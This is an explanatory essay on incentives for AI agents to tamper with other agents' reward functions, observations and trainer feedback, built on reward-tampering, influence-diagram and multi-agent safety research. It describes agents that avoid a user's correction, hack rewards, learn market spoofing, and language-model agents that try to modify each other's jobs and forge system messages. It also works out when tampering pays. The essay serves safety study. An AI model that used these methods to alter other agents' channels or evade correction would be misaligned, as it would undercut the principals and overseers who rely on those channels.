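# Incentives to tamper with other agents' reward and observation channels

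## Background: reward, observations and diagrams of incentives

Many artificial agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. When several agents share an environment, one can sometimes do better by changing the reward or information that another receives, because this changes how the other agent behaves.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game, the Escape Room, to show how one agent can gain by rewarding another. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever before the other can leave through a door. An agent earns 10 points for leaving, loses 1 for pulling the lever, and counts only its own points. Neither agent has a reason to pull, and agents that learn separately from their own points never reach a positive score. If the first agent sends the second 2 points whenever it pulls the lever, pulling brings the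 second agent 2 − 1 = 1 point. Once the second agent has learned to pull, the first collects 10 points at the door, or 8 if the gift comes out of its own score.

Yang and colleagues deliberately gave their agents this power to encourage cooperation, so using it is not tampering. An agent that found an unauthorised way to alter another agent's reward would have the same motive to use it. Ward (2021) raised this problem for agents that learn their rewards from people in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, and called it neglected in an informal summary of a paper on the subject. Most of the groundwork concerns the simpler case of a single agent interfering with its own reward.

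### Reward, policy and training

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a numerical reward $R_t$. An episode is a run of steps from start to finish. The agent's policy, $\pi(A_t \mid S_t)$, gives the probability of each available action in each state. A standard agent's only objective is to maximize the expected sum of its rewards over the episode.

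Training is the search for a policy that scores well. In the method that Yang and colleagues use, the policy is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The agent plays an episode, and the training program records each action and the total reward that followed it. The program then adjusts the parameters to make actions followed by more reward more probable, and repeats this process many times. Since these adjustments depend on the reward, changing only the reward generally produces a different policy.

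When one agent rewards another to influence it, the effect on behaviour can be delayed. In the Escape Room game, the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, which usually span many episodes. A giver that maximises its score within one episode may therefore never see the benefit of its gift. Yang and colleagues found that adding a "give reward" action to a standard learner worked poorly. Their own agent learns what to give through a separate calculation of how a gift would change the recipient's next update, and how the updated recipient's behaviour would change the giver's score. With this calculation, the agents consistently reached the best outcome in the game.

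An agent rarely has access to the full state of its environment. It receives an observation $O_t$, such as a camera image, a message or a log entry, and its policy chooses each action based on the observations and actions so far. The observation channel consists of the sensors, messages and records that supply these observations. Changing that channel can alter an agent's behaviour immediately, without further training, because the existing policy receives different input.

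### Intended reward and received reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2019, use a gridworld as their running example. A gridworld is a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. This one contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and the agent pushes objects by walking into them. At each step it receives

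$$R_t = \text{diamonds in the goal area} - \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

The formula matches the task because the designer wrote both. In practice, the designer has a purpose in mind, the intended reward, and a program or learned model, the implemented reward function, computes the reward the agent actually receives. Everitt and colleagues write the intended reward as $R(S_t; \Theta^R_*)$ and the received reward as $R(S_t; \Theta^R_t)$. The parameters $\Theta^R_*$ stay fixed, while $\Theta^R_t$ can change from step to step through the user's corrections or the agent's own actions.

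The two rewards can differ without any tampering. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a learned approximation of human preferences, and the language model can find answers that the reward model scores too highly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of safety gridworlds to language models and reports the same pattern. Training directly on the reward reliably raised the signal that the agent received, while a hidden measure of safe performance did not improve and sometimes fell. The usual term is reward hacking, which Ward, Everitt and colleagues use for any case in which a system scores well on a flawed objective without doing the intended task.

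Tampering with reward means interfering with the reward channel, which is everything that determines the reward an agent receives, including the implemented reward function, its parameters and its inputs. An agent tampers if it rewrites the reward function or feeds it false data. An agent that finds a state the function values too highly has gamed the function without changing it or feeding it false data, so it has not tampered.

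### Two ways to tamper with one's own reward

The first kind of tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe is tampering with the reward function itself. A designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually, if certain conditions hold. Typically, the agent must not alter the function's source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. The agent tampers if it causes one of these conditions to fail. For example, some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a particular sequence of moves execute arbitrary code, so a capable agent could use the game's controls to give itself a high score. The best-known biological parallel is an experiment in which rats pressed a button to activate an electrode in their brain's pleasure centre and neglected to eat and sleep.

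In a modified version of the rocks-and-diamonds world the reward function is part of the board. Two parameters set the value of each object:

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times \text{diamonds in the goal area} + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times \text{rocks in the goal area}.$$

One parameter sets the reward for diamonds and another sets the reward for rocks. Each switches between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on the matching tile. Visiting another tile, which represents the user, sets the parameters to their intended values of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode begins with a mistaken reward function that rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and the designer relies on the agent not to avoid the user's tile and to stay off the parameter tiles.

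An optimal standard agent sets both reward parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. Suppose one diamond and two rocks lie in the goal area. The mistaken initial reward function gives 2 − 1 = 1 per step, and after tampering the agent receives 3. The intended reward for the same board is 1 − 2 = −1.

Walking around the user also counts as tampering, although the agent alters nothing and only avoids a correction. This follows from the designer's conditions, since in the mathematics of the board a parameter tile is the same as any other tile. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that nobody can identify reward-function tampering from a standard Markov decision process alone. One must also know which part of the environment serves as the reward function and how the designer meant it to work. They also note that the agent has nothing to gain from changing the implemented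 function if it already gives the maximum reward in every state.

The second kind of tampering leaves the reward function intact and corrupts its input. A reward function relies on some relationship between sensor readings and the facts that matter for the task. This relationship may vary within limits, as when a robot turns its head, but tampering pushes it outside the range the designer intended. In the gridworld version, the agent sees only four cells near it, and the reward depends on the diamonds that appear in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a sticker on a lens. The agent receives the most reward by covering all four cells with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

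When an agent and its reward function share sensors, corrupting the reward function's input also deprives the agent of information it needs for its own choices. Everitt and colleagues point out that separate sensors remove this drawback and so strengthen the net incentive to tamper.

Learning agents do fall into such traps in practice. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents on a key-and-door puzzle with a bonus tied to internal "need" variables. A free action that reset those variables cut the average success rate over training from 0.829 to 0.136.

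Papers define "wireheading" differently. Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for tampering with the reward program or its output, whereas *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to any interference with how rewards are computed or observed. The line between tampering and ordinary reward hacking is also less clear than the definitions suggest. As an example of reward hacking, the 2025 paper describes a robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to hold the object. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, this looks more like input tampering, since the gripper's position broke the usual link between what the camera showed and whether the robot had grasped anything.

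For each kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe at least one design that removes the incentive, and they use a particular type of graph to argue for most of these designs.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utilities, whose expected sum the agent maximises, and circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link, which marks something the agent knows when it chooses.

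Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. A machine-learning system recommends a daily calorie intake, and its utility is the user's fitness, which depends on the recommendation and on the user's physical activity. The system cannot measure activity directly, but it observes the step count on a fitness tracker, which activity affects. The diagram therefore has an information link to the recommendation from the step count but not from activity, so the system's policy can depend only on steps.

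The graph shows only which variables may affect which. A full model also specifies, for each node other than a decision, the probability of each value given the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent's policy supplies the probabilities for the decision. Together, these probabilities determine the policy's expected utility.

With a graph in hand one can ask which variables the agent would gain by influencing. An agent has a control incentive over a variable $X$ if it can influence $X$ and thereby raise its own utility. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make the idea exact with a thought experiment. Take an agent with an optimal policy, and imagine that $X$ takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the actual decision still governs every other effect on utility. Write $U_{X_d}$ for the utility that results. The agent has an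 instrumental control incentive over $X$, given what it knows when it decides, if for every optimal policy

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U].$$

The graphical test is much simpler than the definition. A diagram with a single decision $D$ allows a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node. The "only if" direction has a short proof. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, the agent's decision does not affect $X$. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ does not affect utility. In both cases, the two expectations are equal.

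One example is a system that recommends posts and receives reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. A path therefore runs from posts through opinions to clicks, so the system may gain by shifting the user's opinions, perhaps towards more emotional ones that make clicks easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system has no control incentive over them because no arrow leads to them from its decision. If the designers replace actual clicks with clicks predicted from a model of the original opinions, the path through the influenced opinions disappears, and so does the incentive to shift them.

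Under this criterion, a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. If there is no path, no choice of probabilities and utilities consistent with the graph can create the incentive. If there is a path, some choice of numbers creates it, but the actual numbers may not. For example, a diagram may include an arrow from users' opinions to their clicks, but if real users clicked on the same posts whatever their opinions, manipulating those opinions would not increase clicks. The diagram also does not show how strong an incentive is.

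Even a conclusion that no incentive exists depends on how the diagram is drawn. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and an overlooked side effect can invalidate the conclusion. The diagram is more reliable where its arrows follow from the designers' own choices, such as which data a reward program reads, than where they rest on guesses about how people will react.

Both kinds of tampering in the rocks-and-diamonds world appear as paths in the diagram. The designer wants the agent's first action to affect the next reward through the next state. The action can also affect that reward through the reward parameters, bypassing the state of the rocks and diamonds. In input tampering, the action can affect the relationship between state and observation, which changes the observation and therefore the reward.

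If every path in the diagram from an observation to the agent's utility goes through one of the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative. A robot that wipes its camera lens to see better has this incentive.

### Several agents in one diagram

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extends influence diagrams to games. Each decision node and utility node belongs to a particular agent, and all agents share the chance nodes. In the introductory example, which also appears in a paper of the same title (Koller and Milch, 2001), a tree in Bob's garden blocks his neighbour Alice's view of the sea. She considers poisoning it before she decides whether to build a patio. Bob cannot see the poisoning, but he can see whether the tree looks sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice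 will know whether the doctor came, but not how the tree is doing.

The example also shows how one agent's best choice can depend on another agent's policy. To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice has to know how Bob responds to a sick tree. Bob does not need to know Alice's policy, because poison kills the tree only by making it sick, and he can see whether it is sick.

Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model and each agent's expected utility is a definite number. A policy is a best response if, with the other agents' policies held fixed, no alternative would give its owner a higher expected utility. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, with $\pi^{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$ and $U^i$ for agent $i$'s total utility, the condition for every agent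 is

$$\pi^i \in \arg\max_{\hat{\pi}^i} \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{\pi}^i,\, \pi^{-i})}\left[U^i\right].$$

The definition covers changes by one agent at a time. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent, and a game can have several equilibria.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses a job market as an example. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether the worker went to university, but not whether the worker is hard-working, and decides whether to offer a job. The worker gains 5 from getting the job, and going to university reduces the payoff by 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, and gets 0 by rejecting a lazy one.

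Suppose half of all workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. The firm's expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, compared with −0.5 if it rejects everyone, and a worker who studied would only lower their own payoff. In another equilibrium, everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. A lazy worker then gets 5 − 2 = 3, which is better than the 0 from not going, and the firm again expects 0.5. The payoff function is the same in both equilibria, but workers have an incentive to study only in the second. We therefore have to specify the other agents' policies when we claim that an agent gains by some move in a game.

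The Escape Room raises a further difficulty for reading incentives off a graph, because the path criterion in *Agent Incentives* covers only diagrams with a single decision. In a multi-agent diagram of one episode, the first agent's gift has an arrow into the second agent's utility, and the second agent's pull on the lever has an arrow into the first agent's utility. No directed path leads from the gift to the pull, because utility nodes have no outgoing arrows in Koller and Milch's diagrams and the first agent sends its 2 points only after seeing the second agent's action. Within the episode, the gift therefore affects the giver only by reducing its utility.

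The gift is still worthwhile because the second agent adapts its policy to a reward that follows the pull. Hammond and colleagues represent such dependencies in the graph by adding one node for each agent's decision rule and one for the probabilities or payoffs behind each remaining variable. They draw an arrow to a decision rule's node from any other new node whose change would lead a rational agent to change that rule.

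## What counts as tampering with another agent's channel

The agents in the rocks-and-diamonds world interfere with their own reward. When two agents share an environment, one (the tamperer, M) can do the same to the other (the target, T). *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes earlier work on single agents that tamper with their reward signal, their observations, the training of their reward function, the function itself, or a shut-down signal. The three channels that matter most for influencing T are its implemented reward function, its observations, and the feedback its trainers give.

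### The definition

Everitt and colleagues define tampering for an agent's own reward, but their tests extend naturally to a second agent. T's designer relies on the channel's behavior staying within a certain range. M tampers with the channel if M's actions take its behavior outside that range and it would have stayed inside had M left the channel alone.

For the reward function, the range is the designer's conditions on who may change its parameters $\Theta^R_t$ and how. M tampers if it breaks one of these conditions, for instance by editing the parameters or by stopping a user's correction from reaching T. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own. M could write an update for T in the same way.

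T observes $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t)$, where $\Theta^O_t$ describes how T's view depends on the facts that matter for its task. M tampers if it pushes this relationship outside the intended range. Without the restriction to facts that matter for the task, holding a photograph in front of a camera would not count as tampering, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. The photograph breaks a narrower relationship, such as the one between the image and whether a corridor is empty.

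For trainer feedback, the designer assumes a probability $P(D_{t+1} \mid \theta, S_t, A_t)$ that a trainer who wants $\theta$ will give the data $D_{t+1}$, given the state and T's action. Designers commonly assume that trainers usually choose the option that better serves their goal. M tampers if it makes the feedback stop following the assumed relationship, and T then draws the wrong conclusion about $\theta$. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with feedback as a form of reward-function tampering, because the feedback determines what the function becomes. With two agents it deserves separate treatment, because M can influence a person without changing any of T's software. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) study how an agent can influence a person so that the person's assistant learns a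 different reward.

The reward and observation channels can overlap. If T's reward function and policy both use the same camera, a false image corrupts both T's reward and its observations.

Definitions of manipulation, by contrast, concern M's effect on T rather than the condition of a channel. In Ward's 2021 talk, M has a manipulation incentive if it can gain by influencing T's decision and can also influence T's reward. A shop that undercuts a rival meets both conditions, because the price cut reduces the rival's profit and leads the rival to change its prices. Ward's informal summary of the 2022 paper adds that T must end up worse off, which is also true of the shop's rival. One commenter objected that almost all communication to groups would then count as manipulation, since nearly every action leaves somebody worse off.

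A price cut or a speech to a group is not tampering if it stays within the range that others rely on, no matter how much anyone loses by it. T may even appear to benefit from tampering. For example, if M rewrites T's reward function to return the maximum in every state, T's implemented reward rises while its intended reward may fall sharply. A harm condition therefore has to specify which reward it refers to.

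Tampering does not have to be secret either. An open threat to a trainer can take her feedback out of range just as a secret one can. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, cites a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and a reader replied that what counts as covert depends on social norms. M can also tamper by accident, for example by knocking T's camera out of position, so an act of tampering does not prove that M had an incentive to tamper.

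### Whose intention sets the range

With one agent, Everitt and colleagues can let the user's assumptions set the range, whether or not the user has stated them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. If M and T have different principals, T's principal may rely on things that M's principal never agreed to.

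Suppose T's designer assumes that every delivery robot on a street broadcasts its position. M's principal never promised this, and M stays silent. If tampering is defined only by what T's designer assumes, M tampers by staying silent. If M's principal defines it, nothing that principal approves of counts as tampering. Neither definition works for every channel.

A workable rule is to let T's principal set the range for the parts that T's side controls: the reward program, its parameters, the sensors and the arrangements with T's trainers. The range for what T observes of other agents' conduct has to come from rules that bind both sides. In poker, for example, players learn about each other's cards from the bets, and a bluff is a bet intended to mislead. The rules allow bluffing but not marking the cards, so only bluffing is within range.

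Knowing how a market works is not always enough to tell which actions in it count as tampering. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, model spoofing and pinging, two ways of trading on a stock market. Spoofers post orders that they mean to cancel, so that other traders misjudge demand. Traders who ping send small orders to detect large hidden ones. Both rely on the same basic idea of market manipulation, but they differ in legal standing, and regulators consider spoofing illegal.

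When agents interact without shared rules, as when two firms' assistants negotiate by email, there may be no defined range for what they show each other. In that case, the definition doesn't determine what counts as tampering until someone supplies a rule.

### Gains through the target's behaviour

An agent that tampers with its own reward channel receives the altered reward. When agent M tampers with agent T's channel, M does not receive T's reward, so the tampering can affect M's utility only through something T does. Ward's 2021 definition requires such a path from M's decision through T's decision to M's reward.

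The difference can be written as a sum. Let $V(c, b)$ be M's expected utility when T's channel is in condition $c$ and T behaves in way $b$. An intact channel $c_0$ leads T to behave as $b_0$, and an altered channel $c_1$ leads it to behave as $b_1$. M's total gain from the alteration is

$$V(c_1, b_1) - V(c_0, b_0) = \big[V(c_1, b_1) - V(c_1, b_0)\big] + \big[V(c_1, b_0) - V(c_0, b_0)\big].$$

The first bracket is what M gains because T behaves differently. The second is what M would gain even if T's behaviour did not change. When M's utility depends on T only through T's behaviour, the second bracket contains only the side effects of tampering, such as the effort and the risk of punishment, so M has no reason to tamper if T does not respond.

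M may therefore want different changes than a self-tamperer would. Suppose T receives 3 for delivering a parcel and 1 for clearing the road, and M wants the road cleared. Adding 10 to both rewards would give T 10 more at every step, but it would not help M, because T would still deliver parcels. M needs to raise the reward for clearing by more than 2, or lower the reward for delivering by more than 2, and a self-tamperer has no comparable reason to lower its own reward.

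The closest single-agent parallel is an agent that tries to control its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge the future by their present reward function and foresee that a new function would change what they do later. Their diagram assigns each later action to a separate agent. The present agent has an incentive to influence the later reward function because that function affects the later action, which in turn affects the present agent's utility. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, such an agent avoids the user so that its later self keeps gathering rocks. M has a similar reason to block corrections to T if T's faulty reward function suits M.

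The separation is less clear if M's utility includes T's reward, as when a designer scores each member of a team by the team's total reward. Raising T's reward then benefits M directly, and the second bracket can be positive.

### Testing the definition

When M gives T points for pulling the lever in the Escape Room, M is not tampering, because the points enter T's reward through an input made for them. If M instead edits T's reward function so that pulling the lever earns an extra 2 points, T still learns to pull it, and M collects 10 points at the door without giving any to T. T behaves the same way in both cases, so its behaviour alone cannot show whether M tampered. The definition distinguishes the two cases by how T's reward changed.

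Bribes are harder to classify. Suppose agent T's reward function counts all the money T receives, and agent M pays T to neglect its work for T's principal. The bribe doesn't change the function, and the function's input is accurate. M has therefore exploited a badly chosen reward function without tampering with it, unless T's designer limited who may pay T and for what.

Hiding from T's camera and altering its feed can both leave T believing that a corridor is empty. If M stands behind a wall, the camera works as its designer expected, since it could never see through walls. If M replaces the feed with an old recording, the image no longer depends on who is in the corridor. Camouflage falls between these cases. The designer may have expected some intruders to wear dark clothes, but perhaps not a coat printed with a pattern that defeats the recognition software.

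Influence on a trainer can be part of the design. Some proposals for supervising capable AI systems give the trainer a helper agent that observes the learning agent and advises her on what feedback to give. The helper might point out an error in a summary that looks credible. The designer intended this influence, and true advice keeps the feedback closer to what the trainer wants. The influence is no longer acceptable if the helper reports errors that don't exist.

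Selective truth is harder to classify. M could tell T's trainer only accurate things while leaving out everything that favours T's current behaviour. This takes the feedback out of range if the designer expected a full account, but not if the designer expected only one side of an argument.

People who label data for a shared system can also misstate their preferences to pull the learned policy towards what they want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under existing methods, a single labeler who does this can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with the group's welfare. This counts as tampering with the feedback channel if the designer relied on honest labels, but not if the designer treated labeling as a vote in which people may act strategically. In that case, the fault lies in the voting method.

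Correcting a faulty reward function without permission can be tampering even if the result is good. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent that stepped once on each parameter tile would turn the mistaken initial function into exactly the intended one. It would still have tampered, because the designer relied on it to stay off those tiles. The same holds if M makes the correction on T's behalf. If the conditions specify who may change the function, the definition determines whether M tampered, but not whether M acted wrongly. Under the harm-based definition in Ward's summary, M would not have manipulated T if the correction left T better off.

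Finally, M may corrupt a channel that it shares with T. Suppose two warehouse robots take both their observations and their rewards from one camera, and M covers the lens with a picture of neatly stacked boxes. M receives 5 more in reward, loses 2 because it can no longer see where it is going, and gains 1 because T stops competing for shelf space. This is tampering with T's channel by definition, even though M's motive is mostly to tamper with its own. Only 1 of its net gain of 4 comes from the effect on T, and M would have covered the lens even if T had been switched off.

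M's loss of 2 gives T some protection, just as an agent has less to gain from corrupting sensors that both it and its reward function use.

### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) provides a broader classification that helps to place these cases. It describes five ways an agent pursuing an imperfect measure of its goal can do badly because of other agents. Its definition of failure does not require malice.

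Accidental steering occurs when several agents together change a system in ways at least one of them did not anticipate. In one model, each agent's influence on a metric stays below a threshold $a$, but their total influence exceeds $a$, and pushing the metric past that point harms the agents' goals. Fishing fleets in different regions can cause a collapse this way because each sees only its local stock. In another example, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

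In a coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Manheim's example is research groups that compete for a fixed pool of money. They put effort into applications instead of research, sometimes so much that the result is a net loss.

In adversarial misalignment, which he also calls adversarial optimization, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of the world. A chess engine may learn to choose the openings in which its opponent is weakest. A trader may make real purchases to start a price movement that draws others in. The victim misreads this movement, but its data feed correctly reported a real price change, so no channel has left its range.

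The two remaining modes each correspond to one of the channels. In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent adds false evidence to the data the victim learns from, or hides true evidence. Manheim's examples include orders that a trader posts only to cancel, false product reviews, efforts to discourage reviews from the customers most likely to be very satisfied or very dissatisfied, and trades made in private so that other traders cannot see them. Market rules permit many private trades, so this mode includes some conduct that isn't tampering. It also leaves out some tampering with observations, because Manheim's definition concerns training data, and a false camera image can mislead T long after training has ended.

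Goal co-option occurs when the opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. In one version, the opponent modifies the victim's reward function, which corresponds to the reward-function channel. In another, it changes the labels used for training, which matches the feedback channel when the labels come from T's trainers. Manheim cites work on a "label flipping" attack, in which changing a limited number of labels severely reduced a classifier's accuracy. A third version, in which the opponent intercepts and changes the victim's output, matches none of the three channels because it changes the outcome without changing T's choice.

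Manheim's opponent alters the stored label, while the agent that Ward and colleagues describe influences the person who supplies the label. Commenting on Ward's summary, Manheim wrote that it went beyond existing work and handled these cases better than his own paper. Hammond and colleagues consider Manheim's paper the closest to their 2025 report, but argue that his focus on over-optimization does not neatly capture every source of multi-agent risk. Tampering is a good example of this limitation, because Manheim defines a failure by the victim's loss, while the incentive to tamper depends on what M gains.

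### Incentives and outside attacks

Much of the technical work on corrupted channels studies attackers designed by researchers. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker sits between the agents and their environment and can override their rewards or actions. It tries, with little interference, to make the agents learn either a policy it has chosen or one that maximises a reward function it has chosen. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an adversary that intercepts sensor data and makes small changes to some agents' observations before they act. The attack succeeds if it increases a measure of unsafe behaviour. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) covers attacks on the human preference data used to train a model.

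These studies can measure how strongly T reacts to a corrupted channel, but they cannot show that an ordinary agent would corrupt it, because the researchers chose the attacker's goal. An agent has an incentive to tamper when changing T's channel makes its ordinary objective, such as profit or deliveries, easier to achieve.

Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, studied both programmed and learned spoofing in a simulated stock market. He first added a trader programmed to spoof and trained a recognizer on its activity. He then replaced that trader with a learning agent that maximized profit, and the agent discovered on its own that spoofing was the best strategy. When Byrd used the recognizer to adjust the agent's reward, it avoided spoofing and remained profitable, but earned less than it would have by spoofing. Hammond and colleagues report a similar result by Shearer and others, in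 which an agent trained for profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled other traders about market conditions.

The two situations can be mathematically the same. One objective in the 2023 attack paper is to maximize the total reward of a chosen group of agents. If the group contains only M, this is M's ordinary objective. The remaining difference is access. The paper assumes an attacker that can override rewards or actions, whereas an agent in normal use has to find a way to do so. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents on a shared job queue tried 153 times to modify one another's jobs, and the queue's permission settings blocked every attempt. The agents also forged a few system messages.

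## When changing another agent's reward pays

An agent that can reach another agent's reward channel does not necessarily gain by altering it. For M to profit from a change in T's behaviour, influence has to run along a particular path:

$$\text{M's decision} \rightarrow \text{T's channel} \rightarrow \text{T's decision} \rightarrow \text{M's utility}.$$

If permissions are secure, M's actions cannot reach T's reward channel, and the path breaks at the start. It breaks at the end if M does equally well whatever T does. In the step between T's reward channel and T's decision, an altered reward function can change what T does if T sees the alteration and plans around it, or if a training program adjusts T's policy to the altered rewards. If T's training is over and T never consults its reward function, editing that function does not change T's behaviour.

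*PIMbot* (2023) follows this path through training. It concerns robots that learn in social dilemmas, where each robot has a selfish reason not to cooperate although all would do better if they all cooperated. The robots can send each other rewards, as in the Escape Room. A manipulative robot always sends the same positive reward, and the others accept it because they have no check on the rewards they receive. According to the paper, this can lead them to act in the sender's favour. A constant reward would not change which action earns the recipient the most, so the manipulation presumably works by replacing an incentive that would have varied with the recipient's actions. The researchers built the robot to manipulate others, so it illustrates the path but is not evidence that ordinary learners find it.

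### A game with one reward parameter

A small game, constructed here as an illustration, shows when an agent gains by changing another agent's reward. T chooses between two actions, A and B. For example, A could be delivering parcels for T's owner, and B could be clearing a road that M uses. T receives 1 if its action matches its reward parameter and 0 otherwise. The parameter is A, as T's designer intended, unless M sets it to B, which reduces M's payoff by 1. Before that reduction, M receives 3 if T plays B and 1 if T plays A.

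| | T plays A | T plays B |
|---|---|---|
| M leaves the parameter at A | M gets 1, T gets 1 | M gets 3, T gets 0 |
| M sets the parameter to B | M gets 0, T gets 0 | M gets 2, T gets 1 |

Suppose first that T sees the parameter before it acts. T then does best by matching the parameter. M gets 3 − 1 = 2 if it tampers and 1 if it does not, so M tampers.

This version also has a Nash equilibrium without tampering. Suppose T's policy is to play A even when the parameter is B. M would get 0 by tampering and 1 by leaving the parameter alone, so it doesn't tamper. T loses nothing by this policy because the parameter never becomes B, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that T would lose 1 by carrying out. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means every agent plays a best response in each part of the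 game that can stand as a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches. Only the equilibrium with tampering is subgame perfect. A designer who could bind T to playing A regardless of the parameter would make the threat credible and remove M's gain from tampering.

Now suppose T cannot see the parameter. If T plays A, tampering lowers M's payoff from 1 to 0. If T plays B, tampering lowers it from 3 to 2. Leaving the parameter alone is therefore M's dominant choice, and T's best response is to play A. In the only Nash equilibrium, M does not tamper, T plays A, and each agent gets 1.

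Between these two cases, T might see the parameter with some probability $q$, without M knowing in advance whether it will. When T doesn't see the parameter, it acts the same way whether or not M has tampered. Tampering therefore raises the probability of B by exactly $q$. Each unit of probability is worth 3 − 1 = 2 to M, and tampering costs 1, so it pays if $2q > 1$, or $q > 1/2$. More generally, if tampering costs $c$, raises the probability of the action M wants by $\Delta$, and M gains $g$ when T takes that action, tampering pays when

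$$g\,\Delta > c.$$

A complete path from M's decision to its utility is compatible with a $\Delta$ too small to cover the cost.

### The difference that commitment makes

T's inability to see its parameter protects it only if its policy does not adapt to what M does. Suppose M chooses first and keeps to its choice, and a training program then adjusts T's policy to the rewards T receives. T still never sees the parameter, but it learns which action earns 1. If M has set the parameter to B, T learns to play B and M gets 2. If M has left it at A, T learns to play A and M gets 1. M therefore tampers, although the payoffs are the same as before.

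This works only if M sticks to its choice. Once T has learned to play B, M would gain by restoring the parameter to A, which saves the cost and raises M's payoff from 2 to 3. T would then receive nothing for playing B and, if it were still learning, would go back to A. M can commit itself by making a lasting edit to T's reward function that it cannot easily undo.

The calculation changes if M must pay for the tampering again in every episode. Suppose T needs $k$ episodes to switch from A to B. M gets 0 in each of those episodes and 2 in each later one, compared with 1 per episode if it leaves T alone. Over $n$ episodes tampering pays if

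$$2(n-k) > n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n > 2k.$$

If M considers only the current episode, it calculates a loss of 1 and stops. Opponent-shaping algorithms account for how other agents learn, so they can include the later gain in M's decision.

### Four reasons to care about a decision

M's choice matters to M in every version of the game. When T can't see the parameter and does not adapt, the choice matters only because tampering lowers M's payoff by 1. *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games* (Pfeffer and Gal, 2007) sorts the ways a decision can matter to an agent in a multi-agent influence diagram into four "reasoning patterns". *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) gives tests for these patterns that a computer can run on the graph.

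An agent's decision has a *direct effect* when it can change the agent's own utility along a path that contains no other agent's decision. M's payment of 1 is an example.

In *manipulation*, an agent influences what another agent does and can also affect that agent's utility. Antos and Pfeffer's test looks for three directed paths:

- from M's decision to T's decision, with no other decision in between;
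- from T's decision to M's utility;
- from M's decision to T's utility, without passing through T's decision.

If T sees its parameter, the game contains all three paths: M's decision affects the parameter, which T observes; T's action affects M's payoff; and the parameter directly affects T's payoff. If T doesn't see the parameter, no arrow leads from the parameter to T's decision, so the path from M's decision to T's decision is missing. The name doesn't imply wrongdoing, since an employer who announces a bonus for night work also fits the pattern.

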